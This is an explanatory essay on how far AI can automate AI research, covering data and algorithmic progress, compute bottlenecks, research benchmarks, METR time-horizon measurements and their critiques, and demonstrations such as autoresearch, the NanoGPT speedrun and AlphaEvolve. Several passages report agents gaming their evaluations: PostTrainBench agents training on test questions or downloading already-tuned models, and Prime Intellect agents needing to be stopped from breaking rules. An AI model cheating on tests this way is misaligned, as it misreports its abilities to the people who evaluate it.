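This result seems to favor the critics, but it depends on a very long extrapolation. The models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the largest LSTM runs used about 100,000 times less compute than the 2023 runs. The study also covers no innovations after 2023 and does not measure reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the earlier estimate, warns against relying too much on one paper. But Ho thinks gains from scale and better training data each explain part of the rapid progress. Data seems the more likely explanation for the most recent gains, since models improved over the preceding year without much growth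 in training compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data directly by training small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplying these figures gives 44, but the combined gain was only about 15-fold over the whole period, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, improvements helped less in combination than their separate gains would suggest. Adding up an AI system's separate benchmark wins could therefore exaggerate how much it has advanced the field.

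The result for data is good evidence that scorable work matters. The newer collections came from much larger scrapes of the internet and better filters, including classifiers trained to predict which text would improve a model. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could find many such gains just by training on different data and comparing the results. Benchmarks already test agents on similar work. But the gain may be smaller in large models, because they can tolerate more low-quality text and because strict filtering may leave so little text that a model has to repeat it many times, which is less effective.

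Efficiency scores also miss some of the value of better recipes. Patel and Han argue that model research contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable and within the available memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, gives the example of MQA, a 2019 change that made it practical for Transformers to handle much longer inputs. At any fixed input length, MQA performed worse than the original design, so an agent told to improve performance at a fixed length would have rejected it. Later changes recovered most of the loss.

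The Chinchilla rule, meanwhile, corrected a mistake in interpreting results. An influential rule from 2020 had recommended too little training text for large models. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the experiments, parameters missing from the count and a poorly chosen training setting. A program could have scored every one of those training runs correctly, but somebody still had to doubt the conclusion. (Nobody knows how many developers followed the earlier rule, so the 3.7-fold gain is uncertain.)

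Scorable work therefore seems to account for a substantial part of past progress, especially in data, but the largest single gain depended on somebody thinking of the Transformer. A program could still have helped, because the Transformer was well ahead in small runs and would have won a scored comparison once somebody had proposed it. Other ideas are harder to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some might make small models worse and large ones better, while Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A laboratory can identify such ideas only if it can afford the larger experiments.

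### Is computing power the limit?

Three of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 suggested that a shortage of computing power could hold back automated research even if AI had the necessary skills. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly affect a released model, and only 10% to final training runs. Chinese companies seem to have had similar ratios. These figures don't prove that computing power is the bottleneck, since a company with plenty of chips might divide them the same way.

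What matters is how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. In the standard model, if $\sigma$ is above 1, enough additional researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If it is below 1, the chips put a ceiling on the rate of progress however many researchers there are. In the extreme case of $\sigma=0$, research output is

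$$R=\min(aL,\,bE)$$

where $L$ is research labor, $E$ is computing for experiments, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If computing is the scarce input, doubling the number of researchers achieves nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from changes in the relative prices of labor and computing, and got opposite results from two versions of their model. In the basic version, labor could easily replace computing. In the version that accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, $\sigma$ was close to zero, meaning labor could hardly replace computing. Which result applies depends on whether progress requires experiments near the size of the largest models.

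Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and suggest ways to get better evidence. A company could randomly vary how much labor and computing power each team gets, but this would be expensive. It could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper.

Laboratories might also find ways around a shortage of computing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions better predictions from small experiments, cheaper experiments, approaches that need less computing, and improvements that need no experiments at all. Results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that predicting from small experiments is difficult, because some of the most valuable changes look modest in small models. Ho expects computing to be a strong constraint but thinks it may limit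 improvements in data less. The historical record can't settle the matter because software and computing advanced together, so their effects are hard to separate.

A shortage of computing would make choosing better experiments much more valuable than writing experiment code faster, which helps little when the chips are already busy. Jaffe and Sherburn define a researcher with twice the experimental taste as one who reaches the same score with half the computing, so better taste has the same effect as faster chips. Making each experiment run more efficiently also frees up chips, and a program can easily score that work.

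Efficiency work may reach a limit, however. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a GPU. If a kernel runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, further work can at most double its efficiency. They expect AI to help more with running models efficiently than with designing architectures, because checking the results takes fewer resources. If both kinds of progress are necessary, AI could produce a burst of improvement that stalls when architectures become the main obstacle.

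Automated researchers also need chips to run on. In 2024, the interviewees who worried about computing suggested that companies might prefer to use spare capacity for experiments and larger models. Two years later, according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently considers coding agents worth some of its chips, though Cunningham and colleagues think this work probably still accounts for a small share of research spending.

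A limited supply of training data could also constrain AI progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this would slow a rapid acceleration but not stop it.

### How readily each skill can be scored

| Skill | Evidence that it matters | How readily a program can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems and directions | Six of eight interviewees stressed it; the switch to Transformers may be the largest past gain in efficiency | Poorly, because the value of a choice may become clear only much later or in much larger models |
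| Designing and selecting experiments | Experiments use most research computing, so better choices save chips | Fairly well once somebody has set the problem and the measure of success |
| Writing code and debugging | All eight interviewees described it as important and slow | Easily when code fails with a clear error; poorly when it runs but gives wrong results |
| Making code and models run faster | It frees chips for more experiments | Very easily, though some components have little room left to improve |
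| Selecting and filtering training data | It gave larger gains than better model recipes in small training runs | Easily in small models; expensively in large ones |
| Keeping large training runs stable | Much model research served to make larger runs possible | Partly: a crash is easy to detect, but a realistic test needs many chips |
| Interpreting results | A mistaken reading of small experiments led to poor advice on training large models | Poorly, unless somebody already knows the right conclusion |
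| Communicating and coordinating | Six of eight interviewees described it as important | Very poorly, because it depends on other people and several projects at once |

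## Benchmarks that a program can score

The main benchmarks of AI research mostly test whether an agent can write code, make it run faster and train small models, though a few newer ones also require the agent to invent a method. In all of them, people made some of the research decisions before the agent started.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What determines the score | What people decided in advance |
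|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Descriptions and data from 75 past Kaggle contests | Accuracy on hidden test data, converted into medals | The question, the data and the measure of success |
| RE-Bench | Seven engineering problems, with GPUs to work on | How far the agent improves a given measure, such as running time | The problem and the measure |
| PaperBench | The text of 20 published AI papers | The share of detailed requirements that the agent's code meets | The question, the method, the experiments and the expected results |
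| PostTrainBench | A small untuned language model and a target test | The tuned model's result on that test | The model, the target ability and the time limit |
| MLS-Bench | 140 tasks that ask for better machine-learning methods | Performance compared with methods from human experts | Which part of the system to improve, and how to compare methods |
| MLRC-Bench | Code and data from seven research competitions | Improvement over a basic solution, on hidden tests | The research problem and the basic solution |

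### Engineering contests

In MLE-bench, an agent trains a model on a contest's data and predicts the answers for a hidden test set. It earns a medal if its result would have won one on the original leaderboard. In the first results, from 2024, the best agent combined OpenAI's model o1-preview with a scaffold called AIDE. It earned a medal in 16.9% of attempts with 24 hours and one GPU, according to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). By January 2026, a specialized agent, ML-Master 2.0, had reached 56.4%.

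The medals allow only a rough comparison with people. Many of the original test sets were not available, so the benchmark's builders made new ones from the contests' training data, and they acknowledge that these are not exactly equivalent. With eight tries at each contest, the 2024 agent won at least one medal in 34.1% of contests, about double its single-attempt rate, but the extra tries are useful only if a person or a program can pick out the good entry.

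RE-Bench compares agents with humans more carefully. 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at its seven problems, working in the same environments as the agents. One problem is to make a GPU kernel run faster, and another is to predict the best settings for a large training run from small experiments. In the original results, from late 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when each had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher when each had eight hours, and twice as high as the best agent when each had 32.

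People often cited this result to argue that AI was good at quick work and humans were good at long work. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, nobody worked for 32 hours. The benchmark's builders took the best of four separate eight-hour attempts by different people, so the comparison cannot show what one person would achieve by building on four days of work. The models have also improved a great deal since then. METR added the seven problems to the tasks it uses to calculate time horizons, and by January 2026 the newest models failed at relatively few of those tasks.

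Although RE-Bench is scored automatically, the agent still has to decide which changes to try, how to divide its time and when a result is good enough to keep. These choices take some experimental taste, but the agent does not have to judge whether the goal it is given, such as a faster kernel, is worth pursuing.

### Reproducing papers, tuning models and inventing methods

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether an agent can reproduce research. The agent reads a paper from a leading machine-learning conference and writes code that repeats its experiments, without access to the original code. The builders worked with the papers' authors to break the 20 papers into 8,316 requirements, and a language model judges whether the agent's code meets them. The best agent at the time, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21% of them by weight. On a subset of three papers, people with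 PhDs in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for the best model tested on that subset.

Those scores are out of date, but the benchmark's design still shows how much of a research project a difficult benchmark can leave out. The paper the agent must replicate already contains the question, the method, the list of experiments and the expected results. An agent that scored 100% would be very useful to a laboratory, since researchers often rebuild other people's methods before trying to improve on them. But it would not have had to decide what to study or to interpret a surprising result.

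SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gives a sense of how much such preparation helps. Scientists divided its 65 main problems into 288 smaller steps. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the steps but only 4.6% of the main problems, partly because one wrong step fails the whole problem. When the scientists did more of the thinking by also supplying the background knowledge, the same model solved 12.3% of the main problems, almost three times as many. Because the scientists chose the steps, the benchmark cannot show whether a model could have divided up the problems itself.

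PostTrainBench is closer to the daily work of an AI company. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. The agent receives a small model that has not been post-trained, ten hours on one GPU, and a test on which the model should do well. It decides what data to gather and how to train. In results from early 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, while the versions tuned by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. The developers had much more time and computing power, and they were tuning their models for general use. Agents sometimes beat the developers' versions on a narrow target. One agent brought a small Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, where Google's own version scored 67%.

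Some agents in PostTrainBench also cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or downloading a model that somebody else had already tuned. A program that reads only the final score would have counted these runs as successes. The reliability of an automatic score therefore depends on checking how the agent obtained it, which often requires people.

MLS-Bench goes furthest toward testing invention. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent must devise a better method, such as an improved algorithm, which is compared with those of human experts. Kirgis and colleagues, who otherwise criticize verifiable tests, write that MLS-Bench comes closest to their own open-ended setting. They also note that an agent may change only a narrow part of the code. This keeps the comparison fair, because the agent cannot win by changing something unrelated, such as the amount of training. But it also means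 that somebody has already found the part of the system that needs a new idea. The restriction would exclude a change like replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which meant redesigning the whole model.

MLRC-Bench also tests new methods, using problems from seven research competitions. An agent's score is the share of the gap it closes between the basic solution and the best human entry, and the score is negative if the agent does worse than the basic solution. In 2025 the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap. A language model also rated how novel the agents' ideas were, and its ratings had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well the ideas worked.

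The ratings did not help predict which ideas would succeed in these competitions, which is a reason to be wary of judging research ideas without testing them. The novelty ratings may still have been right, since, as Zhang and colleagues explain, an idea can be new and still fail. Novelty may also still be valuable in research. The agents in the study were weak, so few of their ideas worked at all, and a competition score doesn't measure the value of an idea that helps only in a larger model or a later project.

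### How METR calculates a time horizon

Each of these benchmarks has its own scale, so a score of 56% on one is hard to compare with 23% on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon as a common unit. METR has used it since, and its chart of time horizons against model release dates has become one of the main inputs to forecasts of automated AI research.

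METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. An agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

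$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.7, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes.

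A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster. It also does not mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length evidently made some of those tasks much harder for it.

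The horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) presented a larger set of 228 tasks, on which horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. On those tasks, the original GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had one of more than five hours.

Even people who follow these numbers closely have underestimated how fast they would rise. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already looked much too cautious, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to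 its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Messier tasks and the chess objection

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have a result that a program can check. Much real work lacks these features, so Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", giving each task one point for each of 16 properties that applied. A task is messier, for example, if the agent can make a mistake it cannot undo, if the situation changes while the agent works, if the agent has to find out what information it needs, or if it has no easy way to check its own work.

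Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a stall on the messier ones. This is some of the best evidence against the view that AI progress is confined to tidy problems.

The finding covers only the difference between clean tasks and slightly messy ones, though, and research lies outside the range tested. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR has since found another sign of the same problem, as agents' results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic score.

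Chess illustrates the more basic objection. Suppose somebody in the 1990s had collected difficult chess positions, timed how long strong players needed to find the best move, and fitted METR's curve to the results of chess programs. Players in correspondence chess can spend days on a single move, and the programs of the time could find many such moves, so this method would have given the programs time horizons of hours or days. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not do any other work that takes a person even a minute.

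Chess is an extreme example of how poorly human working time can measure difficulty for an AI. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a LessWrong essay, describes how this measure became the main input to a forecast that millions of people have read or watched, and raises the concern that it spread confidence the evidence did not justify. *Where's my ten minute AGI* points out that horizons had passed an hour when it was written, yet many ordinary tasks that take people an hour or even ten minutes remained unautomated. Its main explanation is that the horizons are very specific to the kinds of tasks METR chose.

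METR largely agrees. It expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and its own study of other fields found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. The chess objection is also weaker for AI research than for work in general, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the first two make up much of what AI researchers do. A horizon on these tasks is therefore some evidence of how well AI can do that part of the job, though weaker evidence about the rest.

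The gap between the benchmark and real work may be very large even within AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam did not have METR measurements for all of these models and estimated the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Some of the gap probably also arises because METR times people who are new to the task and compares a horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do. An employee who knows the code may finish the same job much faster, which shortens the AI's horizon on that job even if the AI does equally well. Neither the estimation method nor the difference in workers'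 experience seems enough to explain a factor of 33.

### How far to trust the numbers

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, and METR has the least data on them. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the other 26. To measure the rest, it would have to pay skilled people to spend days on each task, often several people per task because some attempts fail.

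A small set of tasks also makes it easier to raise a model's horizon without making the model generally better. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original set, many of them cybersecurity contests. METR had published descriptions of the topics, and a developer who trained a model on similar contests could have lengthened its horizon considerably, even without intending to. The essay gives no evidence that anyone did this deliberately.

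The change to the larger set of tasks shows how much the choice of tasks affects horizon estimates. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, growth since 2023 also looked faster, with the doubling time falling from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty.

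Two independent analyses from autumn 2026 suggest that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The first, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if all the human times were wrong by about as much as individual people's times differ, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

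The same analysis found that METR's horizons may be too short because METR uses only the times of people who succeeded. On a hard task the slower people may give up, so the average comes from the faster ones and the task looks shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR points to an error in the opposite direction, since its testers take longer than a professional who has the background knowledge for the same work. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, which could also affect the growth rate. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

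The other analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tests whether equal steps on METR's scale are equally difficult. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 to 30 minutes is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Outside that range, the relationship was close to what METR assumes.

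Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the next tenfold increase. Models crossed the flat range between GPT-4 and the systems of early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in that period may have required little real improvement. The flat range does not explain the growth since then, which occurred at lengths where difficulty does rise, but it is a reason to be careful about extending a trend that includes it.

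### METR's November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, 2026, presents new measurements that address several of these criticisms. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." The new tests include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes the main finding as continued exponential growth on some abilities, with models weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

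Two of the new tests concern judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. This is real AI research of a kind the graders do for a living, so they are unusually well placed to tell whether a design is worth using. They considered none useful. In the other test, models rated philosophical arguments, and did so worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, as one of five tasks in METR (2026), an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

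The result on evaluation design is not as clearly negative as it sounds. METR also described the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on that task, and the models of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar." The first description is hard to reconcile with the statement that no design was useful, unless a design could clear the bar without being useful. Either way, the models improved noticeably within a year at a task that no program can score. This fits the critics' claim that judgment lags behind coding, but it is also evidence that judgment is improving.

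The rate at which judgment is improving is much harder to measure. A time horizon comes from thousands of automatic scores, while an expert has to read every evaluation design, and verdicts such as "borderline" cannot be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. The verifiable tests are also getting harder to use, because once a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, its horizon depends on a handful of very long tasks whose human times are mostly estimates. Longer tasks would help, but they take longer to build and cost more to time, and a new generation of models may arrive before they are ready.

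In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and a single test, a low-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved the final text.

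Sayash Kapoor, who argues that agents cannot yet do open-ended research, called the move toward more creative tests a welcome change and was not surprised by the results. METR and its critics now both expect agents to perform worse on work that no program can score, and both want more tests of such work. They still disagree about how much this weakness will slow down AI research, which none of these benchmarks measures.

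### Audits of the benchmarks

METR's horizons have received far more scrutiny than most benchmarks. For the Oxford-led review mentioned earlier, which found that many benchmarks relied on convenient data, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Many benchmarks also claimed to measure broad abilities whose definitions are disputed, such as reasoning. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, so its percentages may not hold for tests of AI research.

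Zhang and colleagues looked at tests of automated research specifically. They sorted the tests by how strong a claim each one can support, using five levels:

1. **Surface plausibility:** the output looks like research.
2. **Task correctness:** the output passes a defined check on a defined task.
3. **Process-grounded competence:** evidence about how the agent worked, checked against stated criteria, explains its result.
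4. **Human- or utility-calibrated performance:** the result relates to expert judgments, human performance or practical benefit.
5. **Scientific contribution:** the work advances its field, with suitable evidence of novelty, sound methods and correct interpretation.

Most of the works the survey selected are at level 2. RE-Bench reaches level 4 because of its controlled comparison with experts. The survey places nothing at level 5 and treats it as a direction for future work. A high score on any of these benchmarks therefore cannot establish that an AI has advanced a field, however difficult the task was. The empty level 5 does not show that AI is incapable of a scientific contribution, because the levels describe the tests. The survey is selective, and its search for new work ended in May 2026.

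Several of the tests it describes show how much can go wrong between one level and the next. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, an agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs that ran without errors 92.2% of the time but did the task correctly only 32.4% of the time. DiscoveryBench gives an agent data and scores the hypothesis it arrives at. Llama-3 scored 12.1 with the data and 11.5 without it, so almost all of its score came from the wording of the question. Both models are old, and current ones would do better. The control run without data is still useful, because a newer model's higher score could just as easily come from better guessing.

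Outsiders also need enough information to check what an agent did. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems, a few of which predate language models or come from fields outside AI. Of the 24, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a particular run. Without a log, outsiders often can't tell whether the published result came from the first attempt or was the best of a hundred. Only 38% reported any method for checking whether a finding was new.

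Ding and colleagues also make the best case for tasks that a program can score. The most trustworthy discoveries they describe came from systems that paired a language model with an automatic checker, such as a program that verifies proofs or runs the proposed code. It hardly matters how many attempts such a system made or how confident it was, since neither affects whether a proof is correct. The results of open-ended research are harder to check automatically, which makes them harder to score and to trust.

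## Record-setting demonstrations and whether the results were used

People usually don't need the result of a benchmark task after it has been scored. The best-known public demonstrations of automated AI research produced results that people could use, such as faster training code or a better way to schedule work in a data center. Kirgis and colleagues still class most of these demonstrations as verifiable tasks, because an automatic score determined which attempts counted. We can also ask who chose the task and why, whether the result still worked in a larger system, and whether anyone adopted it.

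Public demonstrations show what agents can achieve but not how often they achieve it, because successes are more likely to be reported than failures. In July, METR (2026) warned of this bias and said the results are hard to compare with human effort.

### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets a coding agent improve the training of a small language model overnight without supervision. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model and its training code, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains a person's instructions about what to explore.

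The agent then repeats a short cycle, which adlrocha describes in *Auto-research*:

1. It proposes a change to the training code, such as a higher learning rate (which makes each adjustment to the model larger), and edits the file.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text that was not part of the training. The score is in bits per byte, and lower is better.
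4. If the score improved, it keeps the change. If not, it restores the previous version.
5. It starts again with another change.

Suppose the score begins at 1.000. A higher learning rate brings it down to 0.996, so the agent keeps the new rate. Next it removes a layer from the model and the score rises to 1.003, so it puts the layer back and tries something else, starting from 0.996. If each experiment takes five minutes, the agent can run 12 an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

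The loop can make progress even if most of the agent's ideas are bad, because each idea takes only five minutes to test. But two runs of the same code give slightly different scores, so some of the measured improvements are luck. The loop also discards any change that worsens the score at first, even if a second change would have made the first one valuable.

Karpathy let an agent run for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster, but that model was still fairly small. Because of the five-minute limit, the agent also tunes the code to one particular GPU, and adlrocha points out that results are not meant to transfer between machines.

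Other people have taken an interest in the loop itself, including Tobias Lütke, the head of the online-shopping company Shopify, who tried it soon after its release. Reusing the loop is sensible because a laboratory can apply it to its own code and its own score. Owen and Bye count optimizing a defined metric among the things that AI can already do.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Karpathy designed autoresearch for agents, but people were competing in the NanoGPT speedrun before agents could contribute much. In this public contest, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Nobody chose the task to make AI look good, but people who test agents later adopted it partly because it is easy to score. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, calls it a good evaluation and says it is probably also good for training agents, since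 beating the record can serve as the reward.

Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) defend this choice, arguing that benchmarks should have goals that are themselves targets of scientific progress, so that a new best score advances the field. As a first step, they built a test environment based on the speedrun. The speedrun meets their standard only if its tricks work outside the contest.

*Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) examines all 77 NanoGPT speed records from May 2024 to March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At least one of these records produced a method that was used outside the contest. The third record introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers later used in the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. People invented Muon, but its success shows that a contest with a tiny model can produce a method that works in large ones.

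METR also rated how deep each idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newer software library, accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up. Ideas that contestants imported contributed 6.7-fold, and those they invented contributed 1.6-fold. Most of the gain in this contest therefore came from the kind of work that agents already do fairly well. But the most widely influential invention's share of the speed-up understates its value, because other developers could build on it.

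The official history credits four of the 77 records to an AI agent together with a human. METR rated none of the four as deep, but it also found them similar to recent human entries, so four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Owen's interviewees had warned about this kind of silent error. Nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts preceded the four records, how much computing they took or how closely people directed the agents.

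### Ten thousand runs and a search for new ideas

A larger experiment came in May 2026 from Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research. The experiment used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

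The agents relied heavily on people to reach this result. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents, but also to restart them or stop them from breaking the rules. The winning recipe used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had posted online, and Claude found it only after a restart. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also made mistakes in experimental judgment, sometimes trying a new optimizer without first readjusting the learning rate, which can make a good method look bad.

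Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* then prevented copying by running 18 models without internet access. The models started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap, while Claude Opus 5 came second, closing 54%. The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued the promising ones, so these are best results rather than typical ones.

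No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones that the models may have seen in training. Most models had similar ideas, and their results differed because of how they tested them. Weaker models abandoned a family of ideas after one bad run, or mistook their own coding errors for evidence against an idea. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas when the recipe changed. Fable 5 even tested pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved them together, which a simple loop that keeps or reverts each change would have missed.

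The program scored only the number of steps, yet models with better experimental judgment got better scores, which is evidence that a scored task can test more than coding. However, Prime Intellect doubts that methods from this kind of contest would necessarily scale or be used in real model training.

### AlphaEvolve

The clearest example of AI-made improvements in everyday use comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that runs a more elaborate version of the autoresearch cycle. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the system selects which versions to combine and change further. Because it keeps a population of programs, it can develop several approaches at once.

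Google applied AlphaEvolve to problems from its own engineering work, including how to assign jobs to machines in its data centers. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning them. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google Cloud says that AlphaEvolve also sped up a vital part of the training of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

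Google has since extended its use of AlphaEvolve. A year after the first announcement, Google DeepMind (2026) described a change to Spanner, Google's database system, that cut the extra data written to storage by 20%. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also credited AlphaEvolve with helping to design the next generation of TPUs, the company's AI chips. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

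These figures come from Google, which has an interest in publicizing its successes and now sells access to the system. But Google deployed the scheduling rule where it was meant to be used, so there is little doubt about whether a small-scale result would carry over. The gains can also help AI research directly by freeing chips for experiments, although Google does not say how much of the recovered 0.7% went to research.

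AlphaEvolve still depends on somebody knowing what to measure. Google Cloud tells customers to begin by writing a scoring function, which rates candidate programs on qualities such as correctness and speed. Writing one is fairly straightforward for a scheduling rule, but it may be most of the research for a question such as whether a model's reasoning can be trusted.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researcher

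Anthropic tried to automate research on a question of that kind in its experiment on weak supervisors, where agents closed 97% of a performance gap and people closed 23%. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a problem a program could score, and that most alignment research can't be scored this way. They hope to give agents the problems that can be, so that people have more time for vaguer ones.

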